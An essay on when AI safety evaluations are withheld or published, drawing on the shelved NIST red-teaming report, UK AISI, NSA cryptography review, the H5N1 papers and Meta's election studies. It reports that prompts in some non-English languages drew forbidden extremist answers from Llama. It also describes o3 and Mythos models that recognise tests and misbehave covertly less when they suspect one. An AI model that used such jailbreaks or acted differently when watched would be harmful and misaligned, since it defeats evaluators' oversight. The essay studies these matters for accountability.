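The participants tested four systems, including Meta's Llama model and a tool that generates video avatars. They used NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI and found some of its categories too unclear to apply, so the report criticised the sponsor's work as well as the companies' products. One participant said that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu worked especially well for getting forbidden answers from Llama, including instructions for joining extremist groups. Meta had sent representatives, so it could have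 learned about the problem without a report, but other developers whose models had the same weakness had no such opportunity.

It is unclear who decided to withhold the report, or why. NIST finished it near the end of the Biden administration and, by one account, feared a clash with the incoming administration. If so, officials may have held it back before anyone from the new administration asked them to. Participants had other theories, such as that attention had shifted to AI's possible use in weapons of mass destruction. Hostility to this kind of testing is an unlikely explanation, because the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar exercise.

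### Why an unclassified report can stay unpublished

To classify a report, an official with the legal authority must decide that releasing it could damage national security, mark the document and specify when the secrecy ends. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information also forbade officials to classify something merely to prevent embarrassment. These rules create a record of the decision and identify someone who is responsible for it, though they don't stop every abuse.

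An official can tell an agency's staff by telephone not to publish a report, without giving a reason or an end date, and the report stays unclassified on a government server. NSDD-189 protects university research, but it wasn't written to give an agency's own staff a right to publish, and those staff have no grant agreement to enforce. Managers can also withhold a report without being told to, if they guess that their next superiors would dislike it, as may have happened with the Virginia study.

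The centre's mandate directs staff to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might threaten national security, but they could do that without publishing anything. An openness requirement that research only be unclassified would not have prevented the June halt or the decision to shelve the Virginia report.

Labeling a report "unclassified" does have some value. Staff can discuss the results with outside experts who have no security clearance, if their managers allow it, and Congress can receive the report without special handling. An employee who leaks the report to a journalist may lose their job, but is much less likely to be prosecuted than one who leaks classified material. Still, leaking is not a very good safeguard, because it depends on someone risking their career.

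### What other rules would add

Federal agencies have scientific-integrity policies, which generally forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. Such a policy would help a scientist at the centre if an appointee changed "safeguards failed" to "safeguards performed well". It would help less against delay, because the appointee could accept every finding and say the report must wait for the new testing framework. Scientists usually have to complain within the agency and can't sue to enforce the policy. President Trump's May 2025 order on reproducible research puts a senior appointee, chosen by the agency's head, in charge of alleged violations of that order, so a complaint about political interference might go to a political appointee.

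The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, including unpublished reports. How much this helps depends on whose model the centre tested. If the centre had finished the GLM-5.2 assessment but not published it, a journalist would have a fairly strong claim to the report, because anyone can download the model and its Chinese developer hadn't supplied it in confidence. If the report concerned an unreleased American model, the centre could cite the law's protection for confidential business information. The law therefore helps least with American models, which the government has the most reason to keep quiet about.

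The centre could also call the report a draft, since the law protects many internal deliberations. Even a successful request can take months or years, and it may yield little, as the request for the National Security Agency's restricted journal did. The new reporting arrangement could add another obstacle, because the law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. If the unnamed White House office is exempt too, nobody could use the law to obtain its own records of any discussion about softening a finding.

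A statutory duty to publish would be stronger, because an official who told the centre to withhold an assessment would be telling it to break the law. A rough model is car safety, where the Associated Press notes that government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the results and share them with the public. Congress could require the centre to release each assessment within, for example, 60 days of finishing it. A named official could withhold any part he or she thought too dangerous to release, but would have to give Congress a written reason and publish the rest. Five Democratic senators asked for something similar in August, when they requested an unclassified account of the administration's policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary.

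A duty to publish "as appropriate" would leave the June instruction lawful. A deadline that began when the centre finished a report would give managers a reason never to finish it, so the deadline should run from the start of each test, and the centre should list the test at that point. Even then, someone outside the agency would have to enforce the duty, since US government bodies have often missed the legal deadline for posting clinical trial results.

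Representative Jay Obernolte has already sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law. He thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It now gets $10 million. A larger budget and a legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but they wouldn't require it to publish unless Congress also wrote that into the law.

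### The case for the White House

Officials haven't publicly explained the halt in detail, so their reasons have to be inferred. The Journal connects the tighter control to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. An assessment that identifies the best free model for developing attacks, and reports that its safeguards won't block such use, could help criminals as well as defenders. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued for giving security more weight when evaluating models.

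Another possible reason is administrative. The order created a new testing process, and the government may not have wanted the centre to issue its own verdicts before it had decided who was in charge. A pause of a few weeks for that purpose would be normal, but this explanation is less convincing for the silence in the autumn, because the administration had finished the framework in August.

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because even excellent reports from an independent centre aren't much use if the people making decisions ignore them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives an example from when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, and Fall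 reportedly gave or received a briefing on its abilities, yet the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

But if the centre gains influence, outsiders have more reason to want to see its results. The administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and the five senators complained of a "black-box" process. If secret tests guided such a decision, nobody outside could check whether the results justified it. Critics also fear that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. OpenAI, however, lobbied for a stronger centre. It may have preferred voluntary tests by technical staff to a process in which security officials could delay a product.

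### Britain's AI Security Institute

A government tester can have close ties to political leaders and still publish, as AISI does. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has about six times as much money as the US centre by Transformer's estimate, and eight times as much by the Associated Press's.

UK AISI tests some models because of their public importance. It published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was, when it came out, a candidate for the open-weight model best at cyberattacks. It didn't need the developers' permission to test them, so it could decide which results to publish. It had announced that it would test Kimi K3 once anyone could download the model. If the US government had blocked the joint assessment in July, the UK could probably have published its own results, which is an advantage of having two governments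 study the same model.

Developers have more control when AISI tests their unreleased models. Some of its findings appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that the US centre found. But the developer writes the card and can choose which findings to include and how to describe them.

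When the British government created UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute would release only a selection of results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. The institute also refers to internal testing from 2025 and cited some of the results only later. Without a list of tests, readers can't tell what share of the results is published.

The final decision belongs to the government. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute obliges it to publish assessments, so a minister could give it the same instruction that the US centre reportedly received. British freedom-of-information law is somewhat more helpful to requesters, because officials who withhold commercial information must weigh the public interest in releasing it. The equivalent US exemption has no such test. But the two countries differ mainly in what their governments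 have chosen to do.

### The European Union and China

Researchers funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must share their results publicly as soon as feasible and make peer-reviewed papers free to read. They can make exceptions to protect intellectual property, security or other legitimate interests. Other members of a project normally have 15 days after hearing about a planned publication to object that it would seriously harm their interests. A developer that has joined a university's safety project could use this rule to contest a paper, but it would have to show the harm.

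As in the United States, these terms protect outside researchers better than they protect the public's access to official tests. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the most general AI models and requires it to protect trade secrets. The act has no general requirement to publish each evaluation.

Chinese state funding doesn't rule out publication either. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released risk tests of named Chinese and foreign models. But the government has intervened when a subject became sensitive. In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted, and later removed, notices saying that papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed approval from central authorities. The notices didn't say that the research was classified. Outsiders can't easily tell whether similar orders apply to AI safety, because such orders may not be published.

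## When security is a reason not to publish

A government or developer that withholds a safety report may say that publishing it would be dangerous, and sometimes this is true. If researchers test whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon and find that it can, their records will contain usable instructions. Requiring them to publish those records would be reckless. But if an exception to the openness requirement lets the sponsor decide what is dangerous, the sponsor could withhold almost anything.

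### Four security grounds and a commercial one

The most obvious reason for secrecy is detail that would help an attacker, which can stay dangerous for decades. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its examples of hazardous detail include how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. In cyber research, the equivalent might be working attack code.

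An unpatched flaw is usually a temporary reason not to publish. If researchers describe a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, readers can use it until the developer fixes the problem. After that, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation, unless other models share the weakness.

Test questions may need to be kept secret even if they are harmless to read. A developer could train its next model on published questions, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web, and the model's score would then mean little. The evaluator therefore needs to keep the questions secret from the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says evaluators and companies must work out how much to share without revealing the institute's full testing methods.

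Governments also protect information about their own capabilities. A test might draw on intelligence about a hostile group, or reveal what a country's own hackers can do. The AI Security Institute notes that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might misuse it. This concern wouldn't justify withholding a test that researchers built entirely from public material.

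Trade secrecy is a commercial reason not to publish, since a leaked training method mainly hurts the company that developed it. Loose wording often makes it look like a security reason. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instructs a review body to keep certain information out of its public reports, and lists "confidential business information" alongside national security. McCaslin and colleagues likewise designed their standard to avoid "sensitive or hazardous disclosures", a heading that covers both proprietary methods and security risks.

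It makes sense to store information securely if it could help a terrorist or a competitor. But a reader who learns only that someone removed a "sensitive" passage can't tell which of the two it would have helped. An openness requirement could easily fix this by making the sponsor give the reason for each cut.

### The review of cryptography papers

In the 1970s academics began to publish research on cryptography, the science of making codes, which until then had mostly been the work of governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would give other governments codes it couldn't break, or expose weaknesses in codes the United States still used. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson panel's report on scientific secrecy, describes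 what followed.

The NSA first gained some influence over funding. From 1977 the NSF sent it cryptography proposals for review, but refused to accept advice against a project without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest because it had decided that publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that they ask the NSA about funding instead, but the NSF funded them both.

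A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, then recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would promptly explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or accept the advice. One member of the group, George Davida, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The government had placed one of his own inventions under a secrecy order in 1978 and lifted it only after protests.

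By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, calls the system a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored". That is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Pierce took the phrase from a 1982 book, so it may describe the system's first months. A few institutions may also have supplied most of the papers, since Rivest's university, MIT, already sent all its cryptography research to the NSA.

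The NSA's system seems to have suppressed very little, though neither account shows that it prevented any harm. Authors could ignore the NSA, so the agency had to persuade them, whereas an AI evaluator whose contract has a redaction clause can't simply ignore the developer. The field was also tiny, and the NSA understood the research. Wallerstein warns that both conditions are unusual.

The NSA also had an interest in the outcome, because strong public codes would make its own work harder while many of the benefits would go to banks and other businesses. Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving commercial data unprotected. Rivest and Adleman had already helped invent RSA, a code that later protected much of internet commerce. The agency may have been sincere about the danger, but it was poorly placed to weigh it against the benefits.

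Academics and the government continued to disagree after the voluntary system began. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists pre-publication review clauses in government-sponsored university research as one cause of the conflict.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the group at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) notes that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised NIH on dual-use research (work that can be used for both good and harm),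 whether the groups should publish.

The board spent five and a half weeks on the question, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November it recommended that journals publish the conclusions and give the methods and data only to vetted experts. In a comment quoted by The Scientist, more than 20 members later explained that the potential harm of full publication exceeded its benefits.

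Officials then judged restricted access too difficult to arrange. When the board met again in March 2012, it had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Akst reported in April, in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*, that the head of NIH and the health secretary had agreed. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

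The board may have changed its mind for good reasons. The researchers had revised their papers, and a World Health Organization meeting had favoured full publication. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said that the board's members had come to understand the work's value for public health.

Michael Osterholm, a board member, gave a less flattering explanation in a leaked letter. He said the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", as quoted by Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He wrote that too many of the experts did this kind of flu research themselves, and that officials hadn't invited the disinterested scientists he had suggested. He also called the classified security briefing useless. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected his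 criticism, according to 660 CityNews (2012).

Osterholm was one member among many, and his letter doesn't prove that anyone rigged the meeting. But NIH had paid for the research and administered the board that judged it. If NIH pushed the board, it pushed towards publication, so secrecy isn't always in a sponsor's interest. A funding agency may want its research published and its decision to pay for it vindicated.

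### The current dual-use rules

The United States has rewritten its dual-use rules several times since then. One day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH announced the replacement in July 2026 in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

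The new policy bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could result. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might do this. If it might, their institution prepares a plan to prevent it, and a national review body advises the funding agency. That body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk.

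These are useful safeguards for an AI funder to copy, but they don't settle disputes about secrecy. The funding agencies set up the review body to advise them on what to fund. An agency can also make a grant conditional on limits to sharing information, and the policy gives the review body no role in hearing a researcher's objection to those limits. The ban mostly exempts purely computational research, so it usually wouldn't apply to a test of what a chatbot knows about viruses.

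### The argument for an exception

The argument for a security exception has four premises: the detail is dangerous, withholding it delays misuse, researchers can state the finding without it, and whoever judges the danger has no stake in the finding. If all four are true, the public loses little and gains some safety.

Whether a detail is dangerous depends on what it adds to what an attacker can already find. A model's answer adds very little if it repeats a textbook procedure, but it may add a lot if it explains why an attacker's particular experiment keeps failing, even if every fact it contains is in a library. Judging this takes expertise, and experts can disagree in good faith, as the members of the bird flu board did.

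Withholding a detail delays misuse only if it stays secret. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about nuclear weapons design. Pierce explains that the government later asked the court to lift the order because another source had released the information. Someone else may make the same discovery. If the discovery is a flaw in an open-weight model, anyone with a copy can look for it. A short delay can still be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to fix the problem.

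The bird flu researchers could have stated their main finding, that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, without describing the mutations. But as *The NSABB Recommendations* explains, the proposed cuts were meant to stop others from replicating the work, and scientists often check a result by replicating it. So readers may be unable to fully check a finding published without the dangerous detail. The same is true of a claim that a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, because that figure depends on which requests the testers tried.

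When the sponsor decides what to withhold, the premise that the judge has no stake is false. This is a particular problem in AI safety because findings are often both dangerous and embarrassing. A report that a model's safeguards fail could help attackers and drive away customers. A developer might withhold it for either reason, and its staff might not know which mattered more.

For example, suppose a sponsor receives 100 reports. Ten contain detail that would help an attacker, and another 20 contain nothing dangerous but embarrass the sponsor. A disinterested judge would cut material only from the first ten. If the sponsor also cut the embarrassing material and always gave security as the reason, that reason would be true for only ten of the 30 reports it cut, and readers couldn't tell which ones.

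They also couldn't check the other premises, because the evidence that a detail is harmless, or that the finding makes no sense without it, is in the part they can't see. A foundation that wanted to raise the alarm could exploit this too, by announcing a frightening result based on weak evidence and saying that the evidence was too dangerous to release.

### Designing the exception

A funding agreement can allow some secrecy without leaving the decision to the sponsor. Defining the exception narrowly helps. Pierce contrasts the largely ineffective voluntary press censorship of the First World War with the narrow American code of the Second, which identified the types of military information to withhold and which the press generally followed.

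The simplest design is a delay with an end date. The researchers tell the sponsor what they have found, the sponsor explains the danger, and the agreement sets a date after which they can publish without permission. The NSF included a similar term in Adleman's grant, which required him to hold back results that might need classification for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. It is important that researchers can publish if the sponsor doesn't respond, because otherwise the sponsor could block a report by ignoring it.

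Delaying publication works well for flaws that someone can fix and for test questions that the evaluator plans to retire, but badly for a weapon recipe, which may be just as dangerous in a year. Information about a state's capabilities may need a very long delay. In 1982, for example, the NSA was working on codes and equipment that it expected to use until 2030.

In coordinated disclosure, a common practice in software security, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the company that can fix it, they agree on a deadline, and the researcher publishes once the fix is ready or the deadline arrives. If that company also sponsors the research, the researcher should be able to set the final deadline, because a company that can extend it has little reason to hurry.

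AI models complicate this process. A prompt that works on one company's model may work on several others, so the researcher may have to tell many developers at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't repair every copy. Government evaluators may also hesitate to tell a developer everything they know. The AI Security Institute said it was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security risks.

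Another option is for researchers to publish a summary with the conclusion, methods and scores, and put the dangerous detail in a restricted annex. A custodian stores the annex and decides who can read it. Approved readers can tell the public whether the annex supports the summary. The bird flu board wanted something similar, and its experience suggests that funders should set up the system before anyone needs it. The sponsor shouldn't be the custodian, because it could then admit only friendly readers. The readers also need the right to publish their disagreements.

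The strongest safeguard is a second reviewer who has a security clearance and no tie to the sponsor. The sponsor would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give its reason. The reviewer would read the full report, hear from both the researchers and the sponsor, and decide by a deadline. The reviewer would then publish how many cuts the sponsor had requested for each type of reason and how many were rejected. If most of a sponsor's security claims were rejected, readers would have reason to doubt its later ones.

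Independent review is easier to arrange when the sponsor is a developer, because a government can supply cleared experts who don't work for the company. It is harder when the sponsor is the government, which also controls the clearances. The cryptography appeals committee was only a partial answer. Most of its members would have come from outside the NSA, but government officials would have appointed all of them, and no ruling would have bound both authors and the agency. A judge, or a body that answers to the legislature, would be more independent. Osterholm's complaint suggests that the reviewer should also choose its own witnesses, since whoever controls the agenda and the briefings can steer even honest reviewers.

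### A biological-risk evaluation

This example, adapted from invented ones in McCaslin and colleagues' standard, shows how much a reader could check. Suppose a government institute asks a model 48 questions about why virology experiments fail. It decides in advance that a score below 60 per cent, about what a science undergraduate would get, is strong evidence that the model can't give expert-level help. The model answers 26 correctly, or 54 per cent, and the institute concludes that the risk is low.

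Readers can't check the conclusion if the institute publishes nothing else. Publishing the score, the threshold and the number of questions would let them see that the conclusion is weakly supported, and none of these numbers would help anyone make a weapon. If we treat the questions as a random sample of those the institute could have asked, and each answer as simply right or wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent, so the model's true score could be well above the threshold.

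The institute should also specify which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on. A low score with the safeguards on might mean only that the model refused to answer, and an attacker who got past them could do much better. McCaslin and colleagues say that developers' reports on their models often omit basic details of method. Security concerns can't explain most of these omissions, because details such as the number of questions in a test are rarely worth keeping secret.

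A sample question tells readers more. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the pathogen and laboratory steps, leaving enough to show how complex the task is, and stating whether the question is typical. A biologist could then judge whether the test was too easy, but couldn't check the answer key and would have to trust that the institute hadn't picked an unusually impressive question.

One recommendation is to give details too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the report. A government institute may suit this role when a developer runs the test, but here a government institute ran it and would be vouching for itself. Another country's institute or an independent panel would be a better choice.

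| What the institute releases | What a reader can check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | Who made the claim | The entire test |
| Scores, threshold and methods | Whether the numbers support the conclusion | The quality of the questions and the grading |
| The same, plus a redacted sample question | Whether one question seems hard and relevant | The answer key, and that the sample is typical |
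| The same, plus a statement from an outside reviewer | Who the reviewer is, what they examined and whether they have ties to the institute | The reviewer's judgment |
| The same, plus an annex for vetted experts | Whether those experts agree after regrading the answers | The choice of experts |
| Everything, after a delay | The questions, answers and grading | That nothing changed or went missing during the delay |

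Releasing everything after a delay would let outsiders repeat the test if the model were still available. The institute could safely release harmless questions once it had replaced them. It should never release answers that would work as instructions for a weapon, so the annex is the most openness it can reasonably offer for those.

### Whether openness adds risk

Some objections to openness apply even to research with no obviously dangerous detail. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts* (2026) finds that people could use language models to turn openly shared research materials into proposals for harmful projects. A proposal is far from a successful attack, but the finding suggests that researchers can't judge the danger of a dataset or tool by its intended use alone.

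Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the safety techniques that teach a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about history or politics. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

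This is good evidence that censors use such methods, but weaker evidence that open publication made the censorship possible, since a company that can build a chatbot can probably work out how to make it refuse a question. Ball and Hackemann don't call for an end to the research. They want better ways to detect censorship in AI systems and a wider range of companies building those systems, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an account from their university, LMU.

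Letting sponsors keep safety methods secret would be a poor response to people who worry that the methods could be used for censorship. The potential censors they worry about most are governments and large AI developers, which are also major sponsors of safety research. These sponsors could still use the secret methods to censor, and outside researchers would find it harder to recognise what they had done.

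The security objection to publishing is stronger when researchers find a new technique for removing the safeguards from open-weight models. The technique is itself the finding, and developers can't repair the copies people already have. An independent reviewer might reasonably let the researchers publish how well the technique works but not how to use it. Readers would then know that the safeguards could fail, and vetted experts could check the evidence.

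## Published findings that outsiders cannot check

Researchers can publish most AI safety findings in full without helping an attacker, but readers may still be unable to check them. A chemist can check a published result by buying the same chemicals and repeating the experiment. Checking the 15 per cent rate in the imagined deception study requires the same model, but the developer may have updated or withdrawn it, or given the researchers a version that nobody else can use.

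### A ladder of auditability

A study can be more or less auditable. The first row of the table assumes that outsiders have only the published paper from the deception study, and each later row adds one more thing they can work with.

| What outsiders have | What they could detect | What could still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The paper only | Wrong arithmetic, an overstated conclusion, or a definition of deception that leaves out obvious cases | Mistakes in anything the paper doesn't describe |
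| Prompts and code | A bug in the scoring, or prompts that give the model little reason to deceive | How the graders treated particular conversations |
| Raw transcripts | Doubtful conversations that the group dropped or misjudged | Missing transcripts, or safeguards that the developer tightened for the test |
| A fixed model version | Hand-picked conversations and results that nobody can reproduce | A model that behaves better because it recognises the test |
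| Internal access | Signs inside the model that it recognises the test | Mistakes in interpreting those signs |

A reader with only the paper can calculate that 150 deceptive conversations in 1,000 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 17 per cent. That range accounts for chance but not for overly strict graders. If the group also releases the transcripts, a second team can grade the 90 doubtful conversations without knowing the first team's decisions. If the second team counts only 20 of them as deceptive, the rate falls to 8 per cent, and readers learn that the result depends heavily on who did the grading.

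Outsiders can't tell from the transcripts whether someone removed awkward conversations before release, but they might find out by repeating the test. If they hold 1,000 new conversations with the same version of the model under the same conditions, their rate should be within about three percentage points of the original rate 95 per cent of the time. A rate of 22 per cent would suggest that transcripts were missing or that the conditions had changed.

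Outsiders also need access to the version that the public uses. If the tested version deceives users in 6 per cent of conversations and the public version in 15 per cent, the developer may have tightened its safeguards for the test. Outsiders can't easily confirm which version of a closed model they are using, because it runs only on computers the developer controls.

### How access affects what evaluators can conclude

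*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes also the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

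Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and often only days to run their tests. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow much more time. Charnock and colleagues argue that with better access, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive). More time helps with both because evaluators can fix faulty tests and run them again. The argument is plausible, but it draws on a review of earlier work, so it doesn't establish how many dangers a week-long test would miss.

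Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) provides some direct evidence about models that recognise tests. It describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes speculated in its chain of thought that it was being tested. When researchers removed those passages, the rate of covert actions, a measure of hidden misbehaviour, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An outsider with black-box access could repeat the original test exactly, get the same low rate, and still underestimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

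Apollo wrote this with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and both would benefit from deeper access. But the experiment supports their point, because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't do. Reading the chain of thought isn't always enough either. Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness.

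Internal access makes an evaluator's finding more reliable but also harder to check, which is a problem for an openness requirement. Almost nobody else has the same access, so readers can't look inside Mythos to see whether Anthropic's 6.5 per cent is right. A developer that gives one evaluator deep access would have to give it to a second, unconnected evaluator before anybody could replicate the result.

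Differences in access can also create disagreements where nobody has made a mistake. Before release, a developer may let an evaluator test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to find out the worst it can do. A reader who tries the same prompts after release gets refusals and probably faces a limit on the number of questions. The reader might reasonably conclude that the evaluator exaggerated, although the two tested different versions.

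Findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its system. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. That would help someone deciding whether to use the current model, but checking whether the original evaluators were right requires the old one, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to keep superseded versions available for replication.

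Even auditors with privileged access rely heavily on the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the best of current practice.

Who can repeat a test also depends on who has the computers to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. They may therefore have been unable to repeat an evaluation they had helped design.

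Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, funding and model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. That result is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is still a useful warning to funders, because researchers whose grant pays only for their time may be unable to defend their study by rerunning it.

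### The Canadian guidance

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible. It lists five things to disclose at a minimum: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

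The details would help someone check the deception study. The group would have to publish its instructions to graders, so readers could see how graders were supposed to treat doubtful cases. If the group used another AI model to grade the conversations, it would have to name the version, publish the prompt, and explain how far people had checked the grades. ISED also wants nearly all evaluations to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

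The guidance accepts that evaluators should hold back dangerous data, jailbreak methods and part of the test set. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which may need to know exactly how its safeguards failed.

An evaluator who followed all of this would reach roughly the second row of the table. The guidance recommends enabling replication "where feasible", but it doesn't recommend that evaluators release transcripts or that developers keep old versions running. Its explanation of conflicts of interest covers the evaluator's relationship with the system's developer or deployer. A government institute could easily satisfy that without mentioning that a minister had an interest in the result. The guidance is also only advice, though a funder could make following it a condition of a grant.

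### The Meta election studies

A large social media study tested what strong openness terms can achieve when the sponsor keeps control of the data. In 2020, researchers at Meta approached two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, about studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Stroud and Tucker brought in 15 others.

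The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election negotiated limits on Meta's control over their research. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, add that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta couldn't block any result. The academics also preregistered their plan before they could see the data. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. OpenAI's evaluators in 2026 had less control over publication, since OpenAI could redact their reports.

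The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, two years later than planned. Three of them reported experiments that changed what people saw for three months around the election, and none of these experiments notably changed political attitudes. In one, Nyhan and colleagues showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from people and pages that shared the participants' politics. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the other participants. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered outcomes, including political extremity and belief in false claims.

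The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts and emails. In *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project shouldn't be a model for others because it was "independence by permission".

Wagner explained his verdict in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had individual users' raw data on their own computers. They could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more.

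One episode fits that account. Researchers working on one paper had asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the researchers could have used network data, because another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. But he told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data the academics requested. Both accounts could be true, since researchers can't request data they don't know exists.

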